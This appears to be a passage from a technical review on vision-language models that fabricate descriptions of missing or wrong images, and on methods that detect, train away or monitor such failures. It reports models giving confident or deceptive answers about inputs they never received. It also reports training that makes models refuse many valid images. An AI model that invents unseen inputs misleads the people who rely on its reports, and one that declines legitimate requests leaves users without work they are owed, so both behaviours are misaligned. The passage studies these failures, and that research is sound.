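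### Why training permits it

In October 2026, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, traced mirages to the standard training loss. Their first proposition compares the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it. The second knows only how often each answer goes with each question. The difference between their losses is

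$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}-\mathcal{L}^{*}=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)$$

A is the answer, Q is the question, V is the image, and H is entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty. The difference is the information the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose the answer to one type of question is "yes" in 95% of cases, and the image always settles it. A model that reads the image perfectly has a loss of zero, while one that ignores the image and always assigns "yes" a 95% probability has an average loss of 0.20. If the two answers were equally common, the lowest average loss without the image would be 0.69. Training therefore favors using the image, but only weakly when the answer is easy to predict from the question alone.

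This helps to explain why models neglect images, but not why they invent them. In the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues studied, images raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, so ignoring them would sometimes make a model much less accurate. Even a model that read every supplied image perfectly might still describe one that was never supplied.

The second proposition covers that case. If every training question comes with its own image, the loss does not depend at all on what the model does when the image is absent or unrelated. No answer to such an input is ever penalised, and declining is never rewarded. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then answers as if it had averaged over the images that usually accompany the question:

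$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing)=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat{p}(v\mid q)\,dv$$

The left side is the probability of answer a to question q with no image, and p̂(v | q) is the probability the model has learned in training for image v given that question. If most heart traces in the training data show disease, the imagined one probably will too, which would explain the alarming diagnoses. The gap in the training data is a property of the loss, but it is an assumption that a model fills this gap by averaging over possible images.

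### Training models to decline

Their remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that passes image features to the language model, so that a question matches its own image better than other images. The second pairs each training question separately with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline otherwise.

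Ahmed and colleagues applied this to ten models, some of them several times with different random seeds, and tested each on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models treated 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images as valid evidence. Afterwards the range was 3% to 18%. These are the averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Image shown | Outcome measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
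| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Model declines | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images from the same field remain difficult. If a hospital's software attached another patient's chest X-ray, the trained model might well still answer.

The main drawback of training is unnecessary refusals. If a hospital sent 10,000 requests and 100 of them had blank images, training would, at these rates, prevent about 74 mirages but cause about 1,200 extra refusals of valid images. The refusal rate is also hard to predict, as it ranged from 3.5% to 25% across the four runs. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, declined 44% of valid images. Instructions alone did worse. Telling the original Qwen model to abstain when necessary cut mirages to 7% but made it decline 38% of valid images.

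Tests with parts of the training data support the second proposition. On a separate set of questions, further training with correct images alone raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages for blank images, but the model still treated 92% of wrong images as valid. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about a correct image left the overall mirage rate at 77%. A model seems to learn to refuse mainly the kinds of bad input it has seen in training.

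The evidence for the first stage is weaker. Used alone, it raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45% to 73%. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model which ignores the image cannot be optimal under a related loss, but when they trained with that loss, mirages stayed near their original level.

All these rates come from an automatic judge. People checked its verdicts and found that it had flagged 96% of the mirages, but that only 60% of the answers it flagged were mirages. The true rates are therefore probably lower, both before and after training.

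### Missing images in newer commercial models

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI removed images and other important content from some training requests and rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it could not complete the task. OpenAI then tested the model on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with every chart removed. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave a deceptive answer in 9% of cases, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3.

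The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, gives these rates for the next two versions:

| Output rules in the prompt | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the output rules over declining to answer. This accounts for the gap between 89% under strict rules and 54% under lenient ones, but not for the rise from 34% to 54% under lenient rules. Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar effect in the original Qwen model, where an instruction to answer directly raised the mirage rate from 45% to 90%. After the model was trained to decline, the same instruction raised the rate only from 14% to 16%. An application that accepts only a number should at least reserve one permitted output to indicate a missing image.

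GPT-5 also produced mirages in the Stanford study, despite its low rate on the charts. The prompts and settings differed, but the contrast suggests that a model's result on one test of missing images does not reliably predict its result on another.

Tests of newer Claude models suggest further improvement. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs. These tests are not limited to images, so neither result is directly comparable with Phantom-0.

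### Checking that the right image arrived

The simplest safeguard is for software outside the model to check that an image file is attached, opens correctly and is not blank. This check should run just before the question is sent to the model, because a system made of several programs or AI agents can lose a file after a successful upload. It would have prevented every mirage in Phantom-0, but it would accept an old screenshot or another patient's scan.

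A detector can also check whether the image fits the question. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, and measures how the match changes across CLIP's layers. On 19,004 samples that included blank and unrelated images, 14 vision-language models had mirage rates of 57% to 75%. Withholding answers when the detector found no suitable image reduced the rate to 7.5%.

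The detector classified inputs as related, unrelated or blank with 83.5% accuracy. A scan of the right kind from the wrong patient should be particularly hard to classify, because it may match the question as well as the correct scan does. The detector examines only the question and the image, so it can't detect whether the answering model used the image.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

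An ablation test checks whether a model relied on an image by asking the same question with and without it. If the answer and the confidence are the same both times, the image probably had little influence. Asadi and colleagues want this test to be a standard part of evaluation. They also cite a companion study of heart-imaging models in which a supervising program made such comparisons before releasing an answer. The program reduced the combined system's mirage rate to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still produced mirages. The test's drawback is that each question needs at least two runs of the model.

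If a model gives the same answer without the image, that answer may be a sound inference from the text. For example, a model might diagnose pneumonia with or without the X-ray because the patient's notes describe fever, a cough and crackling sounds in one lung. Three further comparisons help to distinguish sound inference from ignoring the image.

1. **Confidence.** If the notes alone justify 80% and the X-ray raises this to 97%, removing the X-ray should lower the confidence to about 80% even though the diagnosis stays the same.
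2. **A different image.** An engineer can replace the X-ray with one that clearly points to another diagnosis. A model that uses the image should change its answer or at least become less certain.
3. **The stated reasons.** Without the X-ray, a sound answer would cite the notes and mention that the image is missing. If it describes a shadow on the lung, it is a mirage, even if the diagnosis is correct.

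The second comparison is the most informative because it also catches a failure that simply removing the image would miss. A model trained to decline blank images would pass the ablation test because its answer would change when the X-ray disappeared, even if it ignored the content of every valid X-ray. But the second comparison requires suitable replacement images with known answers, such as those Goyal and colleagues found for their balanced dataset. Finding them is practical before a system enters service but difficult for each new patient.

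### Probing the model's activations

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for mirages in answers to questions that did come with an image. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. They labelled an answer as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model expressed uncertainty or declined to answer when the image was missing.

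To keep the probes from learning which topics produce mirages, they reworded each question four times. They then looked for pairs of versions in which only one produced a mirage-like answer. The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers on three benchmarks combined, where guessing would score about 50%.

| What the classifier reads | Ovis2.5 (2B) | Qwen3-VL (32B) |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the answer | 64.9% | 52.2% |
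| Activations with the image present | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Change in activations when the image is removed | 91.8% | 77.4% |

The activations contain some information that the words do not, but a probe that is right 61% or 72% of the time is a weak monitor. The result in the third row looks much better but is partly circular, because the labels depend on how the answer changes without the image, and the activations with and without the image will differ more if one answer is a refusal. This probe also requires running the model both with and without the image, and an engineer could compare those two runs directly.

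The labels have the same problem as a plain ablation test, because a sound inference from the text would also count as mirage-like. Ben-Levi and colleagues therefore measured how much the question's wording changed the model's probability of the correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". On average, the wording multiplied Ovis's probability by about 3.3 on MMMU-Pro but reduced it by a third on VQA-RAD. They suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one that draws on clues in the text and one in which the model forms an internal representation of a false image. They acknowledge that this hypothesis is based on correlations, and nobody has yet tested it by altering the model's activations.

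When Ahmed and colleagues used the released code as a detector, 13.1% of the blank and wrong images still led to mirages, compared with 6.4% for a model trained with the second stage of TIDE. The trained model also retained higher accuracy on valid images (51% compared with 39%).

### Removing guessable questions from benchmarks

The remaining check, B-Clean, applies to the benchmarks themselves. Asadi and colleagues propose running all the models under comparison without images and removing every question that at least one of them gets right. This left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. GPT-5.1, given the images, scored 15.4% on the 240 MicroVQA questions, down from 61.5% on the full benchmark.

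Part of this reduction comes from chance. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time, so B-Clean would remove about half of a benchmark even if every question needed its image. The remaining questions are also unusual, because the text misled all the models or didn't help them. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, and it means the cleaned score understates how well a model reads images in general.

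Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even those comparisons need care, because the models that swapped places on two of the three benchmarks were only one or two points apart after cleaning, which is within the sampling error for about 500 questions. Cleaning also protects a public benchmark only temporarily, since later models may train on the remaining questions, so they favour benchmarks that are private or change regularly.

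## Conflicting and damaged inputs in general-purpose models (2025 to 2026)

Software can check that an image has arrived and opens correctly, but it has more difficulty detecting that the image contradicts the text beside it or is too noisy to support an answer. In these cases, a good system would rely on the more reliable input, and if it could not tell which one that was, it would lower its confidence or report the conflict. Tests published in 2026 show that general-purpose models often do neither.

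### Right in the middle layers, wrong at the end

A question can contain a false claim about a picture, such as asking who is driving the blue car when the only car is red. *CAER* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) put such questions to six open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, which accepted the false claim in 33% to 74% of cases. Each picture also came with a question whose premise was true. For 52% of the pictures, InternVL3-8B answered that question correctly but accepted the false claim in the other one, and Qwen3.5-9B did the same for 24%. These models could apparently read many of the pictures they misdescribed, so poor vision does not fully explain their errors.

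Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong*, looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output becomes a probability for each possible word. The researchers applied that final conversion to every layer, to follow how the preferred answer changed on the way. They used 5,969 questions about photographs, each paired with one true and one false passage of text. At each layer l they compared the probability of the answer in the photograph, v, with that of the answer in the false passage, t:

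$$\mathrm{MDR}^{(l)}=\ln\frac{P^{(l)}(v)}{P^{(l)}(t)}$$

A positive value favours the photograph. If a layer gives "red" 60% and "blue" 20%, the value is ln 3, or 1.1.

When LLaVA-1.6-7B followed the false passage, this measure was on average positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the late ones. The researchers then found the layer where the probabilities changed most abruptly and compared the measure's average before and after it. In 85% of the failures, the average shifted towards the text. In 89% of the cases where the model resisted the false passage, it shifted towards the photograph or held steady.

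The direction of the shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers sorted the cases by final answer. In every failure, the text's answer had to be ahead at the end, so if the photograph's answer was ahead earlier, the shift could only go towards the text. The finding that the correct answer was ever ahead is informative, but it depends on reading the middle layers with a conversion that training fitted only to the last layer. To rule out poor vision, the researchers also dropped every question that the model could not answer reliably with the true passage, but that passage could itself have supplied the answer.

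Their repair, CALRD, needs no training. It takes the top answer at the layer of abrupt change and its probability c. It then computes ρ, the share of that probability that survives to the last layer, capped at 1. If a confident answer has been lost, the method mixes the earlier layer's scores z back into the final ones:

$$\lambda=c\,(1-\rho),\qquad z'=(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{final}}+\lambda\,z_{\text{earlier}}$$

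Suppose there are two possible answers, and "red" has a probability of 80% at the earlier layer and 10% at the end. Then ρ is 0.125 and λ is 0.7. The mixed scores give "red" 58%, so the answer changes back to "red". If "red" had kept its 80%, λ would be zero and nothing would change.

The table shows accuracy with a misleading text, before and after the repair. The second benchmark, PhD-icc, consists of yes-or-no questions.

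| Model | Photographs with false passages | After repair | PhD-icc | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.2% | 41.9% | 27.7% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.4% | 49.5% | 28.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.6% | 77.4% | 60.3% | 63.7% |

Most of the errors remain. The repair adds only about 8% to the computing time, and it raised scores on a standard test of whether models report objects that aren't there, which contains no misleading text. However, it restores whichever answer was ahead in the earlier layers, regardless of whether that answer came from the photograph or the text, and in these tests the photograph was always right. If a photograph were misleading and the late layers had correctly switched to the text, the numbers could be the same as in the example, and the repair would undo the correction.

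### When the order decides

A September 2026 study found no such general preference for text. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested 13 models with written passages that contradicted what the models would otherwise have answered. To establish that answer, they asked each question five times without any passage and kept it only if all five responses agreed. They then supplied the contradicting passage either as ordinary text or as a picture of the same text. A model counted as following a source only if it gave that source's answer in all three of its responses. The preference for images is

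$$G=100\times\frac{F_{\text{image}}-F_{\text{text}}}{F_{\text{image}}+F_{\text{text}}}$$

where F is the share of questions on which the model followed the source. A model that follows the picture on 30% of questions and the text on 10% has a G of +50.

With one passage at a time, nine of the 13 models followed the picture more often than the text on ConflictQA, one of two datasets. This tendency was clear only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (G of +43), GPT-5.4 (+15) and GPT-4o (+10), because the other six had a G below 5. On the other dataset, NQ-Swap, GPT-4o followed the text more often.

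When the models received a text and a picture that contradicted each other, the order mattered a great deal. These are some of the values of G:

| Model | ConflictQA, picture first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, picture first | NQ-Swap, text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79 | +85 | +4 | +19 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2 | +63 | +4 | +7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69 | +74 | +33 | +30 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93 | +59 | −47 | +22 |
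| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −82 | −86 | −31 | −43 |

Reversing the order of the two sources changed the preferred channel for eight models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. In 19 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset, the preference moved towards whichever source came second, although Lee and colleagues call the preference essentially arbitrary. This shift was much weaker on NQ-Swap, where the two passages differ only in the name that answers the question.

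The two studies tested different things, so their results do not conflict. Li, Cheng and colleagues used photographs that were always right, so they can show that following the text causes errors but not whether a model would follow the text when it should. A model that ignored all text would get a perfect score. Lee and colleagues used pictures of text, which isolates the effect of format but reveals little about how models interpret a scene. In their test with two sources, both were false, so no preference was correct and the results measure consistency, not accuracy. A test of whether a model weighs its inputs sensibly would need photographs and passages that are each right in a known share of cases. It would also need to present them in both orders, to show how much of the apparent preference for text is a preference for whatever comes last.

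### Signs that point to the wrong place

Text within an image can also conflict with the rest of the image. For *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the writing in 5,111 photographs, many of them street views, and asked 20 models to estimate where each one was taken. Each scene had five versions: one unedited, one with the writing removed, and three with the writing replaced by text that suited the location, unrelated text, or the name of a place on another continent.

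The false place names raised the median error from 282 km to 1,347 km. In the 1,732 scenes where the false name could be matched to coordinates, 6.5% to 20.1% of estimates, depending on the model, fell within 50 km of the false location. Following the false clue explains only part of the harm, because unrelated text also raised the average error, by 959 km over the versions without writing, compared with 1,577 km for false place names. Ignoring signs would be a poor remedy, because every model did better with the original writing than without it.

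The main test could not show whether the models noticed the conflict, because they had to answer with only coordinates. In a separate test, the researchers asked two older, lightweight models to list the evidence from the scene and from the writing, and to judge whether the two agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 14.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini reported 32.8%. Adding a warning about misleading text raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate to 49.0% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's to 19.3%, and neither model improved at both detecting conflicts and estimating locations.

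Two models are too few to show how newer ones behave. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a model that reported a conflict in every picture would score 100%. Still, the results suggest that engineers should not rely on a model to mention a conflict unprompted, and should test any warning on the model that will receive it.

### Damaged channels and missing channels

Real inputs are more often damaged than false. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) tested 14 models that accept text, sound and visual input on 273 multiple-choice questions that came with text, sound, and a picture or video. The study used four kinds of damage for text (such as deleting words), seven for images (such as adding visual noise) and three for sound (such as muting part of it), at severities of 10, 30, 50 and 70.

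On undamaged inputs, the models scored between 64% and 84%. At the highest severity, deleting words and adding visual noise each lowered scores by about 11 percentage points on average, while lower resolution and distorted sound had little effect. The researchers discarded damaged pictures and recordings that people judged unintelligible. At the highest severity, they discarded 36%, including 83% of the pictures with parts covered up. The remaining examples were probably easier than average, so the results for those kinds of damage may understate the harm.

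The damage also made the questions harder for people, but much less than for the models. On examples where the original answer was still defensible, the most harmful combination of damaged text and images lowered the models' accuracy by 12.0 points and people's by 3.2 points.

A damaged channel could be worse than a missing one if a model keeps relying on it. Kang and colleagues measure this as the accuracy with the channel missing minus the accuracy with it damaged. They report that accuracy was 0.7 to 3.3 points lower with damaged images than with missing ones, and 1.1 to 3.8 points lower with damaged sound than with missing sound. For text, accuracy was lower when it was missing altogether than when it was damaged. The accuracies they list for individual kinds of damage do not match these differences, so the table compares the listed accuracies directly. It covers heavy visual noise and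 whichever heavy cut to the sound was more harmful, muting a segment or removing it.

| Model | Noisy image | No image | Cut sound | No sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.6% | 71.0% | 78.9% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 72.0% | 73.2% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 70.4% | 58.1% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 49.8% | 55.8% | 54.7% | 57.7% |

Of the 14 models, 12 did worse with cut sound than with no sound, which supports the claim for sound. For images, the claim holds for only four models, which did worse with a very noisy image than with no image. Nine did better with the noisy image, and one scored the same. Switching off a noisy camera would therefore help some models and harm others, so an engineer would have to measure the effect on the model in use.

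The most surprising result was that when the image was very noisy, all 14 models were less accurate with mildly damaged text (severity 30) than with heavily damaged text (severity 70), by 0.5 to 3.6 points. This may be because models keep relying on text that looks almost intact but draw more on the image when the text is obviously broken. That would fit the pattern of a silent failure, in which slight damage does more harm because it goes unnoticed.

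Half a point on 273 questions is little more than one question, and several of the models are closely related, so 14 results in the same direction are not 14 independent confirmations. The explanation also does not cover why, with heavily damaged text, the four models tested in most detail scored 1.8 to 5.2 points higher when the image was very noisy than when it was clean. Adding noise should not help, so the tests with two damaged channels may have included easier examples or differed in some other way. The researchers say that the contrast does not identify a cause.

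### Confidence in damaged inputs

The appendix of the same study reports how four of the models rated their own confidence (low, medium or high). The table compares undamaged inputs with the most harmful combination of damage to all three channels.

| Model | ECE, undamaged | ECE, damaged | Wrong answers given with high confidence, undamaged | The same, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.2% | 8.3% | 11.5% | 28.0% |
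| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.1% | 10.9% | 14.8% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 6.4% | 11.1% | 18.6% | 33.7% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 7.6% | 11.9% | 23.4% | 35.2% |

The last two columns understate the change, because damage also increases the number of wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 confident wrong answers per 1,000 questions on undamaged inputs and about 73 on damaged ones. These rates are based on only about 5 and 20 answers, but the rate rose in all four models. The expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to interpret, since it depends on the percentages chosen for "low", "medium" and "high".

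Training can address this directly. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model the same question with a clean and a degraded image, and penalised it if its stated confidence did not fall enough:

$$L=\max\bigl(0,\ c_{\text{degraded}}-c_{\text{clean}}+m+\alpha s\bigr)$$

Here s is the severity of the damage, and m and α set how far the designer requires the model's stated confidence to fall. If the required fall is 10 points and its stated confidence is 90% for the clean image and 88% for the degraded one, the penalty is 0.08. A second penalty applies unless confidence in a correct answer is at least 5 points higher than confidence in a wrong answer to the same question.

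In tests on three open models, the first penalty reduced calibration error and left accuracy largely unchanged, while the second raised accuracy. The first resembles the earlier rule that confidence should not rise when a channel is removed, but it is stricter because it always requires confidence to fall. If the damage misses the part of the image that matters, the correct confidence is the same for both images, so the penalty pushes the model towards underconfidence.

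### Three ways to measure a model's confidence

General-purpose models do not have a single confidence score. An engineer can obtain one in at least three ways.

Token (word or word-part) probabilities come from the calculation that produces the answer. In a multiple-choice question, one scales the probabilities the model assigns to the labels A, B, C and D so that they add up to 1. Stated confidence is a figure the model writes when asked, such as "80%". Agreement across repeated answers is measured by asking the same question several times with some randomness. If eight of ten responses give the same answer, the confidence is 80%. For longer answers, one can group the responses by meaning and compute how evenly they are spread over the groups, a measure called semantic entropy.

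In April 2026, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compared the first two measures for seven models on six benchmarks. They also proposed a way to combine them. It uses five signals: the token probability, the stated confidence, how closely the two agree, the lead of the top option over the second, and how concentrated the probabilities are. A formula turns these signals, φ, into an estimated chance of being right:

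$$\hat{q}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j\phi_j)}},\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

The weights w come from labelled examples. They cannot be negative, so a stronger signal never lowers the estimate. A final step shifts b until the average estimate equals the model's accuracy.

The table gives four of the results. AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

| Model and benchmark | Measure | Token | Stated | Combined |
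|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMBench | ECE | 4.4% | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| | AUROC | 0.904 | 0.459 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | ECE | 28.4% | 21.7% | 7.7% |
| | AUROC | 0.740 | 0.590 | 0.729 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMMU-Pro | ECE | 51.4% | 41.9% | 2.4% |
| | AUROC | 0.503 | 0.704 | 0.605 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6, MMMU-Pro | ECE | 26.5% | 37.2% | 8.5% |
| | AUROC | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.465 |

Neither token probabilities nor stated confidence is reliably better. Token probabilities did well on easy benchmarks, but on harder ones the better choice depended on the model. Combining them nearly always lowered the ECE but did not always help to find the wrong answers. For InternVL3.5-8B, the combination cut the ECE from 42% to 2% but ranked answers worse than stated confidence alone. This is possible partly because the shift to the average accuracy can lower the ECE without changing the order of the answers.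 The shift is correct only while accuracy stays the same. If a damaged camera lowers accuracy, the combined score will be too high, as it would be after temperature scaling.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ECE of 37.6% on MMBench, one of the worst results for stated confidence, may be partly an artefact. The figures imply an accuracy of about 88%, so overconfidence could account for at most 12 points of the ECE, and the rest must come from underconfidence. Dang and colleagues assigned 50% whenever a response omitted its confidence, which would make confidence too low if many responses omitted it.

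Stated confidence can also fail in selective prediction, where only high-confidence answers are accepted. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o's error rate was about 67% overall but about 81% among the answers with the highest stated confidence.

Agreement across repeated answers has a different weakness, because repetition averages out random variation but not a bias that affects every answer. The same is true of repeated sensor readings. If a false caption leads a model to the same wrong answer each time, the agreement is 100%. The study of input order contains many such cases. In its two-source test, every case counted was a unanimous wrong answer, because both sources were false and a model counted as following one only if it did so all three times.

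### Confidence when a description replaces the image

Converting every input into text is one way to resolve or examine a conflict between channels, but the conversion can itself disturb a model's confidence. In *BRIDGING THE MISSING-MODALITY GAP* (May 2026), Kim, Choi and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 4,500 questions about photographs, first with the photograph, then with a detailed description in its place, and finally with a new image generated from that description.

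| Input with the question | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 88.3% | 8.8% |
| Description | 72.3% | 25.4% |
| Picture generated from the description | 84.4% | 14.9% |

The generator received only the description, but its picture restored most of the lost accuracy and much of the calibration. Kim and colleagues conclude that lost information cannot fully explain the overconfidence, and that the model needs some visual input to work as it did in training. This is plausible, although an image generator can also add typical details that happen to be right.

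On school and science questions that never had pictures, the same model answered 39.8% correctly, with an ECE of 42%. The language model it was built on answered 53.9% correctly, with an ECE of 20%. Semantic entropy and another confidence measure gave smaller calibration errors but showed the same difference between the two models, so the problem does not come from token probabilities alone. Adding generated pictures to these questions raised accuracy only to 40.1% and lowered the ECE only to 40%.

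Their remedy is a small added network that produces substitute image features from the text. It raised accuracy to 62.2% and reduced the ECE to 3.7%. That is better than the original language model, so the network must do more than restore what visual training had damaged. The researchers trained the added network on 2,000 questions of the same kind, with answers, which probably explains part of the gain. Calibration also improved on eight benchmarks outside that training set.

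### One confident wrong channel

Researchers use the term modality sabotage for a failure in which one channel is confidently wrong and overrides others that are right. Suppose a system judges whether a speaker is happy or angry. The transcript suggests "happy" with 95% confidence, while the voice and the face each suggest "angry" with 70%. If the system treats the channels as independent and starts with no preference, the odds for "happy" are

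$$\frac{95}{5}\times\frac{30}{70}\times\frac{30}{70}\approx 3.5$$

which is a probability of 78%. If the speaker was being sarcastic, the transcript has overruled two correct channels. With a more realistic confidence of 75% for the transcript, the probability of "happy" would be only 36%, and the answer would be right. The transcript has the same effect as a biased sensor with too small a stated variance.

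An audit for this failure gives the model only the transcript, then only the sound, then only the video. Each time, the model gives its likely answers, its confidence and a short reason. A simple rule then combines these reports. When the correct answer is known, the audit can identify the channels that supported it and any that shifted the combined result away from it. In deployment, where the correct answer is unknown, the audit can only show that the channels disagree and which one dominates.

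If one model produces all the reports, they may share its errors. If three reports on a question with two possible answers are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. But if in half of all cases the model falls back on the same habitual guess for every channel, and that guess is also right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer is right only 76% of the time. Agreement between the reports is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between separate instruments, and an engineer would need labelled cases to measure how much weaker.

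The reports may also misrepresent how the model uses the channels together. Kim and colleagues found that removing the image can make a model badly overconfident, so the report on the transcript alone may come from the condition in which the model's confidence is least reliable. The audit would then attribute to the transcript a level of confidence that the model did not have in the joint answer. Some questions cannot be divided by channel. For example, sarcasm may lie in the contrast between cheerful words and a flat voice, which neither channel contains alone.

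Separate questions have one clear advantage, provided that they are asked in separate conversations. If a false caption appears in the same conversation as the image, it can distort the model's report of the image. *CAER* paired two questions about each picture, one containing a true premise and the other a false claim. For 21% to 52% of the pictures, the models answered the first question correctly but accepted the false claim in the second. A neutral question about the picture could have exposed many of these errors, although the benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest because the true premise may have helped the models.

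Using a different model for each channel would reduce shared errors but probably not remove them. Kang and colleagues counted how many of 273 questions at least ten of their 14 models got wrong. The count was 17 with undamaged inputs, 103 with the most harmful damage to text and images, and 122 when the sound was damaged too. Lower accuracy alone explains some of this increase. Even so, a second model is most likely to repeat the first one's mistake when the inputs are poor, which is when an independent check would be most useful.

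Before relying on an audit, an engineer can test it by damaging one channel at a time in cases with known answers. The audit should report lower confidence in the damaged channel, and its reports on the other channels should stay the same. If confidence in the damaged channel does not fall, the audit will miss the failure it is meant to find. If the other reports change too, the audit is not examining the channels separately.

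## Monitoring systems in service (2018 to 2026)

Testing a system by damaging one input channel at a time requires knowing the right answers. Once the system is in service, those answers usually arrive late or never. A hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and nobody may learn that a car failed to detect a pedestrian who stepped out of the way. Operators therefore monitor what they can measure immediately, such as disagreement between channels and changes in the inputs, and ask people to check a sample of the system's answers.

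### Checks between sensors

Short programs can catch some simple errors. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) describe detections of cars that flicker in and out from one video frame to the next. They note that similar errors contributed to a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in 2018. They propose model assertions, which are functions that read a model's inputs and outputs and return a score for how likely and how severe an error is.

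One assertion compares two detectors on a vehicle. A laser scanner and a camera each feed a network that draws boxes around nearby vehicles. The assertion projects the laser's three-dimensional boxes onto the camera image and counts those that overlap no camera box. If the count is above zero, at least one detector is wrong. The check took 28 lines of code.

To see how often the alarms were justified, Kang and colleagues inspected 50 randomly chosen cases that each assertion had flagged.

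| What sets off the assertion | Flagged cases with a wrong model output |
|---|---|
| A laser box has no matching camera box | 98% |
| Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| A vehicle disappears and reappears | 96% |
| A vehicle appears only briefly | 88% |
| A heart-rhythm diagnosis changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |

Assertions can also find errors that a confidence threshold would miss. In street video, some of the mistakes they caught had confidence scores higher than about 94% of the model's other detections.

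The 98% for laser and camera represents 49 cases out of 50, so the true figure could be as low as 89%. It also depends on the camera network, which scored only 10.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection. When a detector misses that much, nearly every alarm is justified. A better detector would make fewer mistakes for the assertion to find, so a larger share of its alarms would be false.

The table does not show how many errors the assertions missed. The published example of the laser and camera check looks only for laser boxes without a camera match, so it would ignore a pedestrian that only the camera detected. Any overlap counts as a match, even if one box contains a cyclist and the other contains the van behind. If both detectors miss the same object, the check has nothing to compare. Kang and colleagues had not thoroughly tested the method in real time, where a vehicle has little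 time for extra computation.

### How many faults a set of checks can identify

A failed check between a laser and a camera does not show which of them is wrong. Voting among three sensors can identify the faulty one if only one has failed. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) extended this idea to whole perception systems, using a theory first developed for computers whose processors test one another. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) shows how many faults a given set of checks can identify.

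One of their examples has a laser detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that merges the two lists of obstacles. Suppose one check compares the laser's list with the camera's, and another compares the camera's list with the merged one. A single fault produces a distinct pattern:

| Faulty module | Laser and camera | Camera and fusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass |
| Laser | Fail | Pass |
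| Camera | Fail | Fail |
| Fusion | Pass | Fail |

If both checks fail, a camera failure is the only single fault that explains the result. But the laser and the fusion module failing together would give the same pattern, as would three other combinations. The diagnosis is therefore certain only if no more than one module has failed.

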